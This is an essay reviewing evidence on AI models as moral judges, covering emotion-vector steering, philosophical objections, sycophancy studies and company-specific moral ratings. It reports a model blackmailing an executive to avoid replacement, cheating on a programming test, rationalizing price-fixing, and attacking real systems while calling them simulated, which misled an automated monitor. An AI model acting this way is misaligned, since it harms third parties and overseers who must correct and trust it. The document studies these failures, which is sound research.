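Language models also contain something that works like emotion in certain ways, so it would be too simple to treat them as judges with no emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling that emotion, and recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. They averaged this activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is a pattern, or "vector", that represents what is distinctive about an emotion such as desperation.

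The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. Their activity changed, for example, when the researchers altered only the number of milligrams in a message from someone who had taken Tylenol for back pain. The researchers could also use a method called steering, in which they added a vector to the model's activity or subtracted it to see how the model's behavior changed.

In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a company and learns that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too likely to notice that this was a test. They steered the model slightly, by 5% of the usual strength of its internal activity.

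| Steering | Share of trials with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

These figures measure behavior, not moral judgment, but the model's written reasoning suggests that steering can affect either. When steering reduced "calm", the model called its own choice blackmail, writing "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." In this case it resembles a person who knows right from wrong and does wrong anyway. Reducing "nervous" also made blackmail more common, but the model then expressed few moral reservations and argued that blackmail was ethically justified. Its verdict seems to have changed, although the argument may only have been an excuse for a decision already reached. Researchers could check by steering a model in the same ways and asking it whether sending the threat would be permissible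 for another assistant in that position. If it still answered no, steering would have changed its conduct but not its judgment.

No single mood made the model better at everything. Steering it towards "calm" prevented blackmail but increased sycophancy. Steering towards "happy" or "loving" also increased sycophancy, and steering away from any of the three made the model harsher. One test message came from a user who believed that his paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely disagreed and suggested ways to test the idea. When steered towards "loving", it called his ability "a profound gift". This looks much like the problem Bloom describes, in which warmth towards the person in front of you interferes with good judgment.

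Other researchers have found related effects, though not on moral verdicts specifically. Steering worked in all nine small models in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), and in several languages in *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025). Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, report that some emotions improved both performance and safety, but that strengthening an emotion didn't always strengthen its effect. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise found that a small increase in anger made blackmail more common, but a large increase led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with.

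Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't show the model feels anything. It has no heartbeat or hormones, and it uses the same emotion vectors for its own role, for the user and for characters in stories. The vectors also mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news can stay sad for hours. But a state can distort a moral judgment without being felt. The unpleasant stories that made models judge more harshly in the distraction experiments may have worked through representations like these.

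The person asking for advice may also be unable to see such a distortion. In a programming test that no honest solution could pass, adding "desperate" made the model much more likely to cheat. In the example the researchers describe in detail, the model's written reasoning stayed calm.

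## Philosophical arguments from lived experience and stakes

The clinical evidence is about whether a judge's verdicts change when emotions are missing. Some philosophers think a machine would fall short as a moral judge even if its verdicts were usually right, because it has no life of its own, has never suffered, or has nothing to lose.

### Adam and the app

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man, Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher, but he left no instructions, and Adam loves him. Adam downloads an app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give. He follows the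 advice and sleeps easily that night.

Sparrow expects most readers to find this foolish. Yet nobody objects when Brian uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, or when Charles lets a mechanic decide how to fix his car. Charles can tell himself that he acted sensibly even if the mechanic is wrong, but knowing that the app was the best one available won't help Adam if he comes to regret his father's death.

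To explain the difference, Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any competent person could solve Brian's or Charles's problem for him, but a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it.
2. Advice on a moral dilemma gets much of its weight from the adviser's moral authority, which comes from the life she has led and the seriousness with which she speaks.
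3. A machine has no such life, and no face or body that could show whether it is serious.
4. So a machine has no moral authority, and can advise people on moral questions only in the way that a book can.

The first step applies to human advice too. If Adam had phoned a wise aunt, done what she said and given it no more thought, he would have been just as shallow. Sparrow accepts that nobody can escape responsibility for a moral decision by taking advice, whoever gives it. His case against the app in particular therefore depends on the second and third steps.

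Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies with a different version of the story. Hal is an AI that has spent so much time with Adam that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is distraught and short of time, and he has considered flipping a coin. He realizes that nobody knows his father better than he does, and that nobody knows him better than Hal, so he asks Hal which decision fits his values and his father's, knowing that he will have to live with the result. Gogoshin thinks that Adam deserves no criticism for this, which seems right. But Hal has an easier job than the app, because it only has to work out what follows from Adam's values. It could do that equally well for a man whose values were terrible.

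Sparrow also says that words can be profound when a moral exemplar speaks them and banal when printed on a tea towel. Gogoshin answers that someone might read the words on the tea towel, think about them, and decide to live by them. If you can see why advice is right, it hardly matters who gave it. The adviser's life matters more when you can't, because it is evidence about whether to trust her. A woman who has cared for her disabled father for ten years has probably noticed things that Adam hasn't. A machine would need other evidence, such as a good record in similar cases.

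Sparrow's argument seems to be about who has the standing to decide, not about accuracy. Suppose that in cases like Adam's the app is right 90% of the time and thoughtful sons are right 70% of the time. Everything Sparrow says about Adam would still apply. Sparrow would reject this example, because he thinks ethics is too personal for anyone to calculate how reliable a moral adviser is. But he also says that Adam can't make a decision correct just by approving of it. If Adam's decision can be wrong, then some judges could be wrong about such decisions more often than others, even if nobody could measure how often.

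Sparrow's better point, also from Gaita, is that thinking shallowly or sentimentally about a moral question is a way of being wrong about it, not just a cause of wrong answers. If Adam owes his father serious thought, no app can do that thinking for him. This matters less when a hospital decides which of two strangers gets a kidney, because although the patients may want the doctors to take the decision seriously, above all they need it to be right.

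### A judge who has never felt pain

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that machines lack moral understanding. The zombies in her title come from the philosophy of mind, and are imaginary beings that behave exactly as we do but feel nothing. If you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it hurts, it will step off, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to your reason, since it has never felt pain. She argues that acting for moral reasons requires understanding what it means to hurt someone, which requires having felt pain yourself. You don't need to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathize with a woman in labor. She concludes that algorithms aren't moral agents because they feel nothing, and that the people who make and use them are responsible for the harm they cause.

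By definition, though, a zombie would answer any moral question exactly as its human double would. So if zombies are possible, a being that feels nothing could be as reliable a moral judge as a human. Véliz may still be right that it wouldn't be a moral agent. She also denies that psychopaths are moral agents, because they don't respond to moral reasons as reasons, but their moral judgments in the clinical studies were mostly ordinary.

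Véliz also doubts that real machines will ever fully match human moral judgment, because they follow proxies for what matters. A program instructed not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Its programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but new situations would keep requiring new exceptions. Language models don't work from such a list of rules, and they can easily explain why a child's tears are no reason to skip a vaccine. But developers train them on human approval, which is also a proxy, and sycophancy is one result.

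Another thought experiment helps show what a judge without feelings would be missing. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about color vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. We can imagine a different Mary who has never suffered but has read everything about suffering. She knows which nerves are active when someone has a kidney stone, how patients describe the pain, and what they would pay to avoid another one.

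This Mary doesn't know what pain feels like. Some philosophers would say she also doesn't know why it is bad, because people learn that by feeling it. Others think experience only gives people abilities, such as imagining or recognizing pain, so Mary lacks a skill but isn't missing any facts.

Whichever of them is right, the Mary who has never suffered could still reach many correct verdicts. Jackson's Mary could sort tomatoes by color with an instrument that measures light, and might well do it better than most people. Similarly, the Mary who has never suffered could learn from people who have had both that a kidney stone is usually worse than a headache. She could also conclude that torture is one of the worst things anyone can do to a person.

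Mary would have more trouble when her sources were wrong. Anyone who has had a bad toothache would know that a book was wrong to call it a mild tickle, but Mary, who has never had one, would notice only if another source contradicted the book. This makes her worse than we are at correcting errors about familiar kinds of suffering.

It is less clear that Mary would be worse at judging the suffering of creatures that can't describe it, because people who have felt pain have also misjudged it terribly in such creatures. Until the 1980s, doctors who had presumably felt pain themselves often operated on newborns with little or no anesthetic, partly because they believed newborns hardly felt pain. Measurements of the babies' stress hormones helped change medical practice, and Mary could have understood those measurements as well as anyone.

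### Having something to lose

In a 2019 book, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished judgment from reckoning, the kind of calculation that AI already does extremely well. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his definition of judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Smith argued that a system that judges must be able to distinguish its representation of the world from the world itself, and the difference must matter to it. He thought existing computer systems lack this commitment to the world because nothing matters to them, and concluded that they can only reckon.

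If someone types a dose of 500 milligrams instead of 5, a calculator will multiply it by the number of days like any other figure. A good nurse will stop, because she knows the number stands for a drug about to go into a patient, and she doesn't want the patient to die.

The old legal rule that nobody should judge their own case, however, seems to imply that the ideal judge has nothing at stake. The reason for the rule is that people judge badly when they have something to lose. The participants who ignored Batson's coin and took the better task are a small example. Language models may have a similar problem, since the model in Anthropic's test blackmailed an executive when it was about to be replaced.

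A judge can have a stake in who wins, for example because she owns shares in the defendant's company, or a stake in getting the verdict right, because she would lie awake if she jailed an innocent man. The legal rule excludes judges with the first kind of stake, but most defendants would be glad to have a judge with the second. Smith wanted only the second kind. Mitchell explains that by "dispassionate" Smith meant fair and open-minded, but that he thought judgment also involves caring about the world.

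A judge may not need to care about being right in order to be right. Caring makes people more accurate because it leads them to do things like recheck a figure or ask about something that isn't on the form. A machine might do these things for other reasons. Hospital software can flag an unusual dose without caring about anybody, though simple software will catch only the kinds of mistake its designers expected.

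Mitchell worries about mistakes that nobody expects. She recalls a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world and finds that a door labelled "Everything Else" leads outside. She thinks AI still can't reliably deal with situations that nobody anticipated. If she is right, models should do worse than people on unfamiliar moral cases, which researchers can test. A model that did as well as people on those cases would count against Smith's view, at least as a view about accuracy.

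In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, Pamuk (2023) objects that Smith's idea of judgment is highly idealized and tells us less than he thought about when to use AI. A bored official who rejects asylum claims without reading them isn't exercising judgment in Smith's sense either. To choose between him and a model, we would need to know how often each is wrong and how much harm their mistakes do.

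### Seeing an injustice from the inside

According to standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed partly from Marx's ideas about workers, people who are subject to an injustice can see it better than those who aren't. A maid has to understand her employer's moods to keep her job, but her employer can get by without knowing much about the maid's life. Many standpoint theorists add that people have to work for this insight by comparing their experiences and thinking about what causes them. In the 1970s, for example, American women compared what their bosses had done to them and popularized the term "sexual harassment" for behavior that many people had dismissed as flirting. Standpoint theory suggests that an AI would be slow to notice such wrongs because it isn't subject to them.

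Disability is a good test of the theory because researchers can ask insiders and outsiders about the same kind of life. *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994) compares how emergency care providers imagined life after a severe spinal cord injury with what people who had one reported.

| | Emergency care providers, imagining the injury | People with the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Glad to be alive | 18% | 92% |
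| Average or better quality of life | 17% | 86% |

These beliefs could affect who lives, since 28% of the providers thought that a patient's future quality of life should influence which treatments to provide. Such beliefs have persisted since the 1990s. *Surrogate Wars* cites a 2021 study in which 82.4% of physicians thought disabled people had a worse quality of life than other people.

People with disabilities might be exaggerating how well their lives are going, or using the scale differently. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* notes, for example, that people tend to rate their health relative to others of about the same age. But it reports that differences in scale use can't be the main reason for the gap. Healthy people also seem to make mistakes. When they imagine a disability, they focus on what would change and underestimate how well people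 adapt.

The insiders' answers still need careful interpretation. *A Matter of Taste?* argues that people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes them, answer questions about quality of life by describing the good things they still experience, so their answers may be more positive than an overall assessment would be. People who died of their injuries can't answer. Insiders also don't all agree. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* describes a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, based on 153 interviews, in which 54.3% of people with moderate to serious disabilities reported a good or excellent quality of life. Many outsiders would expect a far lower share, but nearly half still did not report a good or excellent quality of life. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*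 cites evidence that becoming disabled can reduce people's well-being, sometimes for a long time.

Only a large distortion could explain a gap between 18% and 92%, so the emergency staff were probably very wrong. But their mistake was mostly factual. They misjudged how life was going for people with spinal cord injuries, who knew better. Whether a hospital should consider quality of life when deciding whom to resuscitate is a separate, moral question, and having the injury doesn't automatically give someone the right answer.

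People adapt to injustice as well as to disability. If a paralyzed man comes to enjoy his life again, his life has improved, and a doctor who thinks he would be better off dead is mistaken. But a woman's contentment after getting used to obeying her husband doesn't show that the arrangement is fair, and an outsider may see the unfairness before she does. Insiders have a clear advantage in knowing what their lives are like, but a less reliable one in knowing whether they are being wronged.

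### What models learn from other people's accounts

A reader can learn, without being injured, that 92% of people with severe spinal cord injuries were glad to be alive, which most of the emergency staff apparently didn't know. People can pass on much of what they know from experience in this way. Language models have read far more memoirs, interviews and forum posts by disabled people than any doctor has, so we might expect them to be unusually well-informed outsiders.

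So far, the evidence suggests that models don't use this information very well. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, gave four models facts about 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked them to predict how satisfied each person was with life. The models correctly predicted lower satisfaction among people who were unemployed or in poor health, but overestimated the difference. This resembles the emergency staff's mistake, although poor health isn't the same as disability. The models also underestimated the importance of income and of feeling free. Their predictions were typically off by 1.6 to 1.8 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.4 for a simple statistical model.

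The statistical model had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to other answers from the same survey. They also didn't ask people to make the same predictions, so the results don't show that the models are worse than human outsiders.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) suggest in *Large language models that replace human participants* that models sound like outsiders because online text rarely states who wrote it. A blind woman's post about train fares usually won't mention that she is blind, and text that does mention blindness is often written by sighted people. A model can therefore be trained on a lot of text by blind people without learning which text reflects their experience.

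To test this, Wang and colleagues collected answers from people in various groups and from outsiders imitating them, then had four models from 2023 answer as members of those groups. Asked what life is like for someone with impaired vision, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. Answering a question on immigration as such a person, one model wrote of regretting being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border", although few sighted people form their views on immigration by looking at the border.

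The problem was not limited to groups that suffer injustice. Models imitating white people sounded like outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons on the equivalent question, perhaps because white people seldom mention their own race. Giving a model a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" often made its answers more like those of real members of the group. This method can't help models imitate blind people, because a name doesn't indicate blindness.

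Models can also portray disability too positively. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared social media posts that three older models wrote as disabled people with real posts from Reddit. The models wrote a lot about pride, strength and acceptance, and left out much of the distress in the real posts. Yet their posts as disabled people contained more negative emotion, and less about careers and fun, than their posts as people in general. The models seem to have treated disability as a struggle that ends in triumph, and rarely as part of ordinary life.

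Both comparisons have weaknesses. People may be more likely to post about a disability when things are going badly, so Reddit posts could make disabled lives look worse than they are. One of the six conditions in the prompts was depression, which would make the models' posts sadder regardless of any bias about disability in general.

All three experiments asked models to predict or imitate people, not to make moral judgments. A model that writes a clumsy post as a blind person might still give good advice about a blind person's medical care. A more direct test would give current models and emergency staff the same treatment decisions about patients with and without spinal cord injuries. It would then check whose choices change for reasons that people with such injuries would reject. The test shouldn't mention quality of life, because a model may know the famous survey results and still not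 use them in its decisions.

### Borrowed intuitions and conscious machines

Bentham's Bulldog's essays on AI and philosophy offer two general replies to arguments like these. The first is that models inherit human intuitions from their training text. This is a good reply to Véliz if the question is accuracy, but models also inherit intuitions about disability from people who have never been disabled. Sparrow would say that the reply misses his point, because a machine with inherited intuitions still hasn't lived a life that could give its words authority.

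The second reply is that if good moral judgment requires consciousness, people could build a conscious AI. Véliz accepts that robots might one day have desires and values of their own, though she thinks they would need to be able to feel, which may require a body. Sparrow finds it hard to imagine a machine whose life could be ruined by guilt. He suspects that if a machine had a face, a body and a place in people's lives that made its remorse believable, it would no longer be clear that it was a machine.

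A conscious AI could also have experiences very unlike ours. Véliz thinks people empathize more easily when their own experiences are similar, so a machine that suffered only when its memory was erased might understand little about hunger or childbirth. If it did suffer as people do, its developers would have to justify making it suffer to get better advice. It would also have interests, so it would be judging its own case whenever someone asked it what people owe to machines.

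## Evidence from deployed systems on what distorts a model's judgment

The case for a machine judge depends on whether a machine could avoid human fatigue, self-interest and partiality without having equally bad distortions of its own. A chatbot doesn't get tired and has no relatives to favor. But its developer has trained it to please customers, to express opinions the company finds acceptable, and to finish the tasks people give it, and any of these could distort its verdicts.

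### Siding with whoever tells the story

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models tell users what they usually hope to hear, that their behavior is acceptable. The study used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged against the writer in every case, but the models endorsed the writer's behavior 51% of the time on average. They also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto work. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned 39% of the time. The models' rate was reported as 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points.

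The paper's human rate for the forum posts is 0% only because the researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people posts from the same forum where both the top comment and a model had judged against the writer. These people still thought the writer was not in the wrong 27% of the time. So the models' 51% is high, but a typical person wouldn't score 0% either.

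*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that does not rely on the forum's verdicts. GPT-4o rewrote 1,591 conflicts from the other party's perspective, and the models judged the two versions separately. In 48% of the pairs, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. In one such conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that his mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the rewritten version, the mother describes a much-needed night out with her coworkers.

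In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated this test on newer models with 1,000 pairs. They also compared the consumer apps with the programming interfaces that developers and most researchers use.

| Model | Cleared both parties in the consumer app | Cleared both parties through the programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
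| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

If exactly one party is in the wrong in each conflict, at least 22% of the ChatGPT app's verdicts were mistaken, compared with at least 10% through the programming interface. Klem and Peters suggest that the difference comes from extra instructions companies give their apps to be warm and supportive, but they couldn't test this, and it wouldn't explain DeepSeek's result. They also cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96% of which relied mainly on programming interfaces. Those studies may have underestimated the sycophancy of most chatbots people use.

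### Flattery or one-sided evidence

A model that clears both parties may be lenient rather than flattering, which could explain DeepSeek's 82%. A model that blamed everybody would get the best possible score of 0% on this test and still be a terrible judge. The two versions of a conflict also emphasize different things, which is why courts hear both parties. A fair-minded stranger might side with the mother after hearing only about her much-needed night out, or with her son after hearing only his version.

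Isley and colleagues tested for flattery more directly. They gave models each forum post as written and again as a neutral third-person account, then compared the verdicts. A model scores 1 for a case if it blames the writer less in the original post, 0 if it blames the writer more, and 0.5 if its verdict is the same. For example, a model that blamed the writer less in 16 cases out of 100, more in 4 and equally in 80 would average 0.56.

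Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025, averaged 0.56. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they showed no overall tendency to favor the person asking. However, a neutral rewrite can't restore facts the asker left out, so some newer models may have stopped deferring to him but still be misled by his version of events. If so, training them to be less agreeable won't help much, and they should instead ask what his sister would say.

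The tendency to side with the asker also came back easily. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to show more openness to the asker's perspective, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead answered first and then softened the wording without changing the verdict, they became much more tactful and their scores barely changed. A company that just tells its chatbot to be nicer may unintentionally change the chatbot's moral verdicts.

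### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and Lee's team also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and as less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In another experiment, telling people the advice came from an AI didn't reduce its effect.

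Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper reports that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. These omissions may partly explain the chatbot's effect.

These experiments compared two chatbots, without a group that talked to neither, so part of the difference could come from the other chatbot making people doubt themselves. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been correct.

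People's preference for flattering advice makes the problem harder to fix. The *ELEPHANT* paper found that the preference data developers use to train models reward sycophantic answers. Training can therefore make users' approval part of a model's standard for a good answer, so unlike a judge who knowingly takes bribes, the model may not detect its own bias.

### Opinions that vary by company

Developers also influence a model's verdicts on cases in which the user has no stake. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 one-sentence descriptions of bad or odd behavior. The models rated how wrong each was from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans surveyed for a 2015 paper. Most of the descriptions were designed around the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people's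 moral intuitions fall into a few basic kinds, called foundations:

| Foundation | Example | Models' ratings compared with Americans' |
|---|---|---|
| Care | A boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway | More severe |
| Fairness | A student copies answers in an exam | More severe |
| Liberty | A man tells his fiancée to join his political party | More severe |
| Loyalty | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year | Less severe |
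| Authority | A girl takes the car after curfew against her father's orders | Less severe |
| Sanctity | A man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it | Less severe |

The gap was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. Models from the same company tended to resemble each other, and for almost every company the more capable models were further from the American average.

Disagreeing with a majority doesn't show that the models were wrong, and a sample from India or from 1950 would have given a different average. American liberals and conservatives disagree about how much loyalty and authority matter, so a model could be far from the average and still agree with millions of Americans. Kirgis suggests that the models may care less about loyalty because it often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for.

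The differences between companies' models are better evidence of error. If there is one correct answer about how wrong an act is, two models that rate it very differently can't both be right. If greater capability were leading models to the moral truth, we would expect different companies' models to converge. The models mostly moved in the same direction, giving more weight to care and less to loyalty, but shared training data could also cause that. Kirgis did not test what caused the differences, and these models are now old.

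### Favoring AI systems and their makers

Shulman worries that ChatGPT might recommend regulations favorable to OpenAI, which would be a more serious kind of partiality, but the evidence for it is weak. GPT-4o's preferences seemed to rank its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, though such preferences may not be meaningful. Models that grade writing often favor their own text, but the style may explain this.

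A direct test of whether models favor their makers would be easy to run. Researchers could describe a dispute between an AI company and a customer, and change only whether the company is OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or an invented firm. If each company's model judged its own maker more leniently than the other models did, that would be good evidence of favoritism. If every model were most lenient toward the same company, the cause might be that company's reputation in the training data. A similar test could replace the AI company with a human professional accused of the same mistake, to see whether models are too lenient toward AI systems.

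### Judging well and acting badly

A model can also correctly judge an act to be wrong and still do it. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its models' behavior, Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a simulated business and rationalized it, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical.

The assessment mainly concerns four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real.

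Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the earlier part of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real. Mythos 5 therefore judged the evidence better when it had no task to finish. During the task, it seems to have fitted its beliefs to its goal, much as people often fit their factual beliefs to their moral views.

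Recklessness also contributed. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

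An organization that uses a model both to do a job and to judge whether the job is ethical could have a separate copy do the judging. That copy should see the evidence but not the first copy's reasoning. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

Teaching a model to judge well can improve how it acts. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) describes training a model on conversations in which it advised users who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. The model then behaved better in tests where it faced that temptation itself. Training it directly on dilemmas like those in one of the tests improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training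 often generalizes poorly. A model's good score on a test that resembles its training is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

### The same mistake in millions of conversations

Suppose that 100 moral questions each have a correct answer, and that 1,000 people ask for advice on each. If they ask human advisers who are wrong 20% of the time, independently of each other, they get about 20,000 wrong answers. If they all ask a single model that is wrong on 10 of the questions, they get 10,000, so the model is more reliable. But with human advisers, about 800 people get the right answer on each question, and anyone who compares answers will soon find that the advisers disagree. When the model is wrong, all 1,000 people get the same wrong answer, and comparing answers seems to confirm it.

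This is an extreme case of the shared bias that a majority vote can't remove. Real models are less uniform, since rewording a question can change their verdicts, but asking the same question again usually doesn't help. Klem and Peters put each pair of stories to the apps three times, and all three results matched in 91% of cases. Random results at the apps' overall rates would have matched only about a third of the time. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared a name with the exercise's fictional target.

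Human advisers can share mistakes too, as they did when experts told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. A developer can correct a model's mistake for everybody at once, if someone notices it. Consulting models from several companies might help people notice such mistakes, but less than consulting the same number of independent advisers, because the models have learned from much of the same text.

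Siding with the asker is an unusual shared mistake because it gives different people opposite verdicts. A brother and sister who consult the same chatbot about their quarrel may each become more confident that they are right.

These mistakes do more harm if people follow the advice, and three experiments published in March 2026 suggest that people don't screen it very well. Participants trusted human advisers more than language models, but advice from either changed participants' moral judgments about equally. In everyday dilemmas, a model's past performance didn't affect how persuasive it was. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have put people off. People might therefore reject advice like some of Delphi's stranger verdicts, but they could still accept a plausible mistake, even from a model with a bad record.

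### What observing use can add

Experimenters choose the questions and usually ask each one in a new conversation, whereas real users decide what to ask and what to leave out, and may return to the same chatbot for months. That history could matter a lot, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models often become more sycophantic when they have a history of interaction with the user. Observing real use could also show what people do after getting advice. Cheng and Lee's team measured how willing people were to apologize, but not whether they actually apologized.

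Large collections of records can also reveal failures too rare for an experiment to catch. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious as the four incidents. Its testing before release had not led it to expect misbehavior this severe. These transcripts came from tests and training, but the same method could find rare and terrible moral advice in customers' conversations. The company would have to protect users' privacy, and an automated reviewer could miss bad advice that it found persuasive.

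Records of use are much less informative about how often ordinary advice is wrong. They contain no correct answers to compare the advice with, and people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel may differ from people who ask a friend. The record of the man's conversation would also give only his side of the quarrel, so a reviewer would be no better able than the chatbot to judge whether he had wronged his sister.
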